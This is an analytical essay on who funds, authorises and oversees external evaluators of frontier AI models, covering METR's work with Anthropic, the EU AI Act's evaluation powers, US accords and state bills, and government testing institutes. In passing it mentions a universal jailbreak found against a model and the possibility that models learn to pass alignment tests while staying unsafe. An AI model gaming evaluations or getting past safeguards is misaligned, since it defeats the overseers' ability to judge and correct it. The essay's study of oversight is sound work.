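Annual audits cost little compared with the revenue of a large AI business. Suppose that six leading developers together earn $200 billion a year, a round number for illustration, and each has one audit a year. Suppose also that, as in Gujarat, someone else repeats a fifth of the work at the same cost. The table uses the upper estimate for AAL-1 from Brundage and colleagues and their minimum for AAL-2. They put AAL-3 at "several million dollars a year", and the table uses $5 million.

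| Level of audit | Cost per developer | Total for six, with repeated work | Levy as a share of revenue | Paid by a developer earning $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $0.6 million | $4.3 million | 0.002% | $1.1 million |
| AAL-2 | $1 million | $7.2 million | 0.004% | $1.8 million |
| AAL-3 | $5 million | $36 million | 0.018% | $9 million |

The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even if AAL-3 audits cost ten times as much, the levy would be only 0.18% of revenue. Koivula and Tlaie instead propose a levy of 0.05% of what a company invests in general-purpose AI. They calculate that this would raise $10 million to $50 million from each leading company, an amount they compare to the average audit fee of a large American corporation. Six companies would contribute $60 million to $300 million, more than the AAL-3 audits in the table would cost. The fund could spend the rest on training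 assessors and improving their methods, since trained assessors and good methods are scarcer than money.

The basis of the levy affects who pays. A levy on revenue would collect almost nothing from a company that was building a powerful model but hadn't sold anything yet. A levy on capital spending would miss much of what a developer spends if it rents computers from a cloud provider. A regulator could charge whichever of the two was higher, or set a minimum fee for anyone training a model above a certain size.

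### Who controls access

If a plant in Gujarat with five chimneys could choose which one the auditor measured, it could pick the cleanest. A randomly assigned, well-paid and honest auditor would then report that chimney's emissions accurately, and a second measurement of the same chimney would confirm the result. The actual audits followed a standard format set by regulation. Plants knew the audit dates in advance and could have run more cleanly on those days, but the colleges' checks were unannounced.

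AI developers still control assessors' access and the scope of their assessments. If a pooled fund replaced all of METR's donors, Anthropic could still end METR's access, and OpenAI could still limit METR's first assessment to one training run.

A developer that lost the right to choose its assessor could also regain much of that power by controlling access. It could reject the fund's evaluators on security grounds until it got one it liked, or accept them but give them less access than it would give an evaluator it trusted. Research on private information in credit ratings suggests that the second is a serious possibility.

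Koivula and Tlaie recognise that funding alone isn't enough, and also call for sufficient access under secure conditions, a protected way for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. A fund could require its members to accept these terms and publish any refusal to hand over records. But if membership were voluntary, the strongest sanction would be expulsion, and a developer with something to hide might be glad to leave. A legal duty to give assessors access, like the one financial auditors rely on, would still apply to developers that left.

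## Legitimacy: who authorises evaluators and to whom they answer

A law that made developers admit assessors would also settle who had authorised the assessors to judge them. At present the developers mostly settle that themselves. An assessor's legitimacy depends on three things:

- authorisation, meaning who gave the assessor its role and who can take it away
- accountability, meaning who can demand an explanation or ask to see its work
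- representation, meaning whose interests shape the questions it asks and the risks it accepts

Skill and independence don't make an evaluator legitimate. A billionaire with no stake in AI could pay a panel of brilliant scientists to decide whether each new model is safe enough to release, and the developers could agree to obey. The panel might estimate the risks better than anyone else. But if it decided that a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster was acceptable, the people who might die could fairly ask who had let the panel accept that risk for them. An evaluator that only measures and reports needs less legitimacy than one that decides whether a model is released.

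AI evaluators mostly measure, but some of their conclusions also include a judgment about what is acceptable. When METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, both relied on an idea of "low" that no public body had set.

### A request from the House of Commons

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows that a capable evaluator willing to criticise a company can still fall short on accountability. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version, and Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, repeats Anthropic's earlier reason, that the missing information could speed up other developers, and adds that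 the information is highly commercially sensitive. White also says that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, and accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR’s work".

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a committee that has to judge the risks to the country and its constituents.

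Byrne has the better argument about confidential access. Anthropic has some reason to hesitate, because nobody can sue an MP for revealing a trade secret in Parliament. But it could let a few members read the report in a supervised room, much as it lets METR's staff read sensitive material on company equipment. The letter goes too far in treating the refusal as a sign that developers put competition ahead of public safety, since slowing rivals could also be a safety measure.

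METR had seen the evidence, but Anthropic decided whether anyone else could see it. The committee therefore had to ask Anthropic, the company being assessed, for permission to check METR's work. If METR had reported to a regulator, the committee could have questioned the regulator.

Even a full copy would make METR accountable to only one country's legislature. Byrne represents British voters, but a catastrophe caused by an American company's model could kill people anywhere, and no national parliament or regulator represents all of them.

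### METR's account of its own role

In 2024 METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to correct people who thought it was already an official auditor. METR said it had not audited anything and did not claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its early work on GPT-4 and Claude had consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect a release. It could not retrain GPT-4 or test the version that OpenAI eventually released.

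METR can now publish its conclusions and has far more access than it did in 2024, so it has become more accountable to the public. Its authorisation has changed much less, since it still works by agreement with each company. In its 2024 statement, METR called for formal arrangements and commitments on access, and said that its future as an evaluator would depend partly on whether governments required developers to provide that access.

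A member of SecureBio, another evaluator, commented on the online post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, wishing that the US government would give such organisations a right to test models before release. Without that right, each developer decides whether to give them access. SecureBio would gain work from such a rule, but it is also well placed to know how hard access is to get without one.

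### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily work fairly well, since both are based on site and can see internal records. But US federal law gives examiners of national banks powers for which METR has no equivalent.

| | Examiner of a US national bank | METR's team at Anthropic |
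|---|---|---|
| Source of the role | Federal law, through a public agency | An agreement with the company |
| Right to enter | The bank must accept regular examinations | Anthropic can end the arrangement |
| Evidence | All the bank's affairs; officers can have to answer under oath | Access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Response to a serious problem | The agency can order changes, impose fines and remove managers | METR can publish its conclusions |
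| Obstruction | A federal crime | No comparable penalty |
| What the public sees | Formal orders, but usually not the examination report | A report, possibly with heavy redactions |
| Payment | The bank pays the agency fees that it can't negotiate | No fee, but free use of models |

Gyges points out that METR's staff know Anthropic could remove them if they became difficult. A banker who lies to a bank examiner risks prosecution, but nobody at Anthropic has a similar reason to fear METR. Gyges overstates bank regulators' power, however, in saying that they can send people to prison, because prosecutors and courts do that.

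METR publishes more of its findings than a bank examiner does. A bank's customers normally don't see its examination report, so they have to trust the agency to act on what it finds. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so it relies on other people reading its reports and putting pressure on the company. Redactions therefore weaken METR more than they would weaken an examiner, who can act on secret evidence.

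METR's powers also vary from one agreement to the next, whereas a bank examiner has the same legal powers whichever part of the accounts is under examination. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers one part of Anthropic's August report. It was written for METR under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Sixteen days later METR published its review of another part of the same report, after seeing much more of the company's private data.

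Gyges accuses METR of complicity for not correcting the banking comparison. That is harsh, given that METR had already published its 2024 disclaimer. But few people who hear the comparison will have read that disclaimer, so a new statement would help.

The best defence of Anthropic's arrangement is that voluntary practice can serve as a model for law. Anthropic and METR can find out now what legislators will need to know if they want to require embedded evaluators, including how many evaluators the work takes, which systems those evaluators must see, and whether they can protect secrets. In the passage Gyges quotes, Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow AI development, and wants every frontier company to accept them. According to White, Amodei has since proposed five principles for safety legislation, and Anthropic has begun taking voluntary steps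 towards them.

But legislators could copy the weak parts of the pattern too. If developers get used to redacting any non-public information, they will probably ask for the same right in a statute. Gyges suggests a stronger voluntary version, a legal agreement in which Anthropic gives an auditor enforceable powers. Such a contract could, for example, run for three years and require Anthropic to explain publicly why it was ending the contract and give six months' notice. METR would still have no power to stop a release, but Anthropic would find it much harder to remove METR after an unwelcome finding.

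### The White House accord

The US government has asked for outside auditors without giving them any legal powers. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord that contained four commitments but no dates. Stan reports that the companies agreed on a timetable on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
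|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for those controls into force, and try to convene independent directors to check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The White House has given the new team and the auditor one shared task, "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Monitoring could range from reading a monthly summary to watching models around the clock. The planned internal controls are a little more specific, and should check models' alignment in critical areas so that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. That is a sensible priority after the attack on Hugging Face, but it leaves open how an auditor should assess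 help with biological weapons or the theft of a model's weights.

A company could meet every deadline and still control the whole process by choosing the auditor, writing the standards and having a committee of its own board review the result. An independent board committee is useful because it can hear about problems that managers would rather hide, but it still owes its duties to the company. The commitments for December and January don't require the auditor to report to the government or the public.

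The president's request gives the auditors some public authorisation. To add accountability, the task force could ask each company to name its auditor, publish the auditor's terms and send the findings to a government body. None of this would need new legislation, though companies could refuse.

### Europe's legal powers

The European Union has gone further. Its voluntary code of practice asks developers to arrange independent outside evaluation of their riskiest models, with the exception described earlier for a shortage of evaluators. A developer that signs the code still finds its own evaluator. The binding AI Act separately lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

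In March 2026 the Commission published a draft regulation on how these evaluations would work. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, describes it for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. The draft would let the Commission demand:

- the model's weights
- access to the computers that run the model and a view of their internal state
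- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees
- an end to any logging that could let the developer track the evaluation

The Commission proposed a legal right to employee-level access about six months before Amodei and Altman promised it voluntarily. Without the ban on tracking, a developer could watch the tests and might adjust the model's behaviour to suit them. No agreement between an American developer and an embedded evaluator is known to include such a ban, which would be hard to reconcile with the developers' practice of logging what evaluators open.

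The draft's rules on who may serve as an expert are weaker. It asks the Commission to consider ties such as shared ownership, staff and contracts over the previous 12 months, but a tie doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, and experts don't have to declare their interests. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency looks back three years at its experts' jobs in the drug industry, and the European Food Safety Authority asks for declarations covering five years. Uuk also points out that the draft's focus on contracts leaves out research funding, seats on advisory boards and access to computing. An expert could therefore depend on free computing from a developer without clearly falling under the rule.

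Stricter rules would exclude people the Commission needs, so Uuk proposes phasing them in. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from a developer, provided they cut all current ties. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous year would exclude a candidate, and the Commission would also consider older ties to the company under evaluation. Throughout, experts would have to wait a year before taking a job with a developer. This is a reasonable compromise, though in the first two years an expert might evaluate the work of people who were colleagues a month earlier.

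The Commission would have a clear legal mandate, but the draft doesn't require it to publish evaluation results, even in summary. METR publishes its conclusions but can't enforce them. Uuk wants the Commission to publish redacted summaries. Without them, journalists, campaigners and the European Parliament would struggle to judge whether the Commission was doing its job.

Representation is also uneven. If a business that builds on someone else's model formally complains about the developer, the Commission would have to hear its views before closing the case, but ordinary users and campaign groups would have no such right. Uuk proposes letting civil society groups, independent researchers and affected businesses submit evidence, as third parties can in European competition cases.

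### American states

American state legislators have tried several times to require audits. California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A 2025 draft of its successor, SB 53, would have started annual audits in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. The law requires large developers to publish a safety policy and disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

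An Illinois bill, HB 4705/SB 3261, would go beyond SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act by requiring verification that companies follow their own safety policies. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AVERI, which works on how to do AI audits, endorsed the bill in April 2026. Such a law would expose a company that broke its promises, but it would do less about a company with a lax policy, because an auditor could honestly report that the company complied.

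Another proposal would have states license private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to decide whether a developer is safe enough. SB 813, as introduced in California in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate such bodies, giving them public authorisation. Developers they certified would have gained a defence against some injury lawsuits. But this protection would have made the certificates valuable even if the certifiers' work was poor, as happened when regulators wrote private credit ratings into law. A state could reduce that risk by treating the certificate as evidence that a court may question.

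### Government testers

If the objection to private evaluators is that no elected official appointed them, governments could do the testing themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute has a public mandate, its own staff and no need to please donors. Ministers answer for it in Parliament, whereas MPs cannot demand a reply from METR, a private evaluator. In November 2026 an MP, David Reed, asked the Foreign Office about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model. Three days later a minister, Chris Elmore, replied that the institute "continues to test the world’s most capable models prior to their deployment" (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*).

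Elmore didn't mention that Britain had authorised the institute to test models but hadn't required any developer to provide them. In September, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Ruberry (2026) writes in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that people in Britain feared that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

A developer can also limit a test it has agreed to. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the institute's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a way to bypass the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version of the safeguards. The fix may well have worked, but Transformer complained that the public had only OpenAI's word for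 it, and that OpenAI had no duty to listen to the institute anyway.

The British government also has ties to the industry. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised them in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. This shows that public bodies need rules on outside interests as much as private evaluators do, though it wasn't a conflict inside the institute, because ARIA doesn't test frontier models. Onwurah also asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough after the attack on Hugging Face.

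In the United States, the worry is political control. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed to include "Super Intelligence", is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News carried the story (*AP sources*, 2026) under a headline saying that this raised concerns about independence. There had been signs of trouble in April. Collin Burns, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, was already completing the formalities to become the centre's director when the department reportedly changed its mind and chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official.

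An elected president's staff can legitimately want to know what a federal agency has found, and telling them makes the centre, in one sense, more accountable to voters. But the request was informal, so it may not have left the record that a written order would give Congress and the courts to examine. The White House also negotiated the accord with the companies that the centre tests, and it wants American AI to succeed. If it heard informally that the centre had found a serious fault in an American model, it might have reasons to keep that quiet.

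A statute can make it harder for a minister or president to interfere with a government institute by fixing the director's term, requiring a published summary of each evaluation and limiting who can see the results before publication. Even then, Gilardi and Maggetti's study of regulators shows that formal independence doesn't guarantee independence in practice. The institute would also be more useful if the law let it require a developer to submit a model. The British institute would then not have needed Anthropic's consent in September, provided it could enforce British law against an American company.

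### Private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. Private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, would do the work, because governments may lack expertise or staff and may adapt too slowly. A public framework would decide who could audit and set standards for their work. It would centre on a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American financial auditors.

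The supervisory body would propose auditing standards, and the government would have the final say on them. Developers and auditors would work under standard terms, which would make it harder for a developer to look for a lenient auditor. A developer could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the developer's board and, in some cases, a regulator would get the full report. If an auditor did poor work, the supervisory body could revoke its accreditation.

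This would give auditors a clearer public mandate than METR has and separate the public's right to a report from a regulator's right to the evidence. A British regulator that received full reports could have told Byrne's committee whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. An American regulator would have no duty to do so, so countries would need agreements to share findings about companies based elsewhere.

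Government approval of the standards would also give voters an indirect say in what auditors look for. The supervisory body could give people who would bear the risks a more direct say by holding public consultations and reserving some of its seats for them. Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover addiction to AI and AI's role in self-harm, as well as hacking and misbehaving models. Parents and doctors may know things about addiction and self-harm that specialists in AI agents don't.

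Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence. A developer that refused would lose only the contract, so this requirement would be weaker than a general law. But it could start sooner, and it would let a government test its standards on a few suppliers before imposing them on all developers.

### Capture, false reassurance and concentration

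The new body might come to serve the industry it supervised. It would have to recruit people who understand frontier AI, and many of them have worked for developers or evaluators, or hope to. Uuk warns that when regulators and safety researchers depend on the same few companies for data, computing power and expertise, oversight becomes less independent. Developers might press for standards they already meet, and established evaluators might favour rules that are expensive for new competitors. Politicians could also weaken the body, as they have recently weakened the PCAOB.

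Funding the supervisory body through a levy fixed by law would give it some protection, because nobody could punish it through the annual budget. It could also publish its reasons for every accreditation it granted or withdrew. It should keep enough technical staff to repeat part of an audit, so that it does not have to take auditors' claims on trust.

False reassurance is harder to prevent, because government approval can make an assessment more believable without making it more accurate. Suppose 10 of 100 audited systems have a serious hidden problem, and auditors find 30% of such problems and never raise a false alarm. They would catch three and issue 97 clean reports, seven of them wrong. A clean report would therefore lower the chance of a hidden problem only from 10% to about 7%. If auditors found 80% of the problems, the chance would fall to about 2%, but a government seal would not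 show readers which detection rate applied.

Cotra, who thinks that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science, points out that it's hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests is safe or has merely learned to pass them. This is a strong objection to licensing auditors to declare a model safe, but a weaker one to supervising narrower work, such as checking whether a company's monitoring was switched on or whether it published all its test results. A supervisory body could begin with these checks and approve broader conclusions only when auditors had methods that justified them.

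The field is also concentrated in a few organisations. METR tests models with OpenAI and Anthropic, has a partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR says it also belongs to a US government consortium on AI safety and a California task force on cybersecurity. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes what evidence developers should produce about those risks and how they could work with METR to share it. METR therefore helps to design the assessment method, applies it, and advises public bodies that might rely on it.

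METR has acquired these roles because it is good at the work and few others can do it. But if its method overlooks something, several governments could overlook it too and mistake their agreement for confirmation. A supervisory body would also hesitate to suspend an evaluator it couldn't replace. Germany's audit regulator found serious failures in EY's work on Wirecard but still let the firm renew its existing contracts.

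A government could make its evaluators easier to replace by paying a second team to repeat part of each assessment with different methods. This would be expensive at first, because the second team would need training and the developer would have to give more people access. To keep the teams from sharing assumptions, the government could recruit the second team from fields such as computer security, accident investigation and public health, and have it choose its own questions before reading the first team's report.
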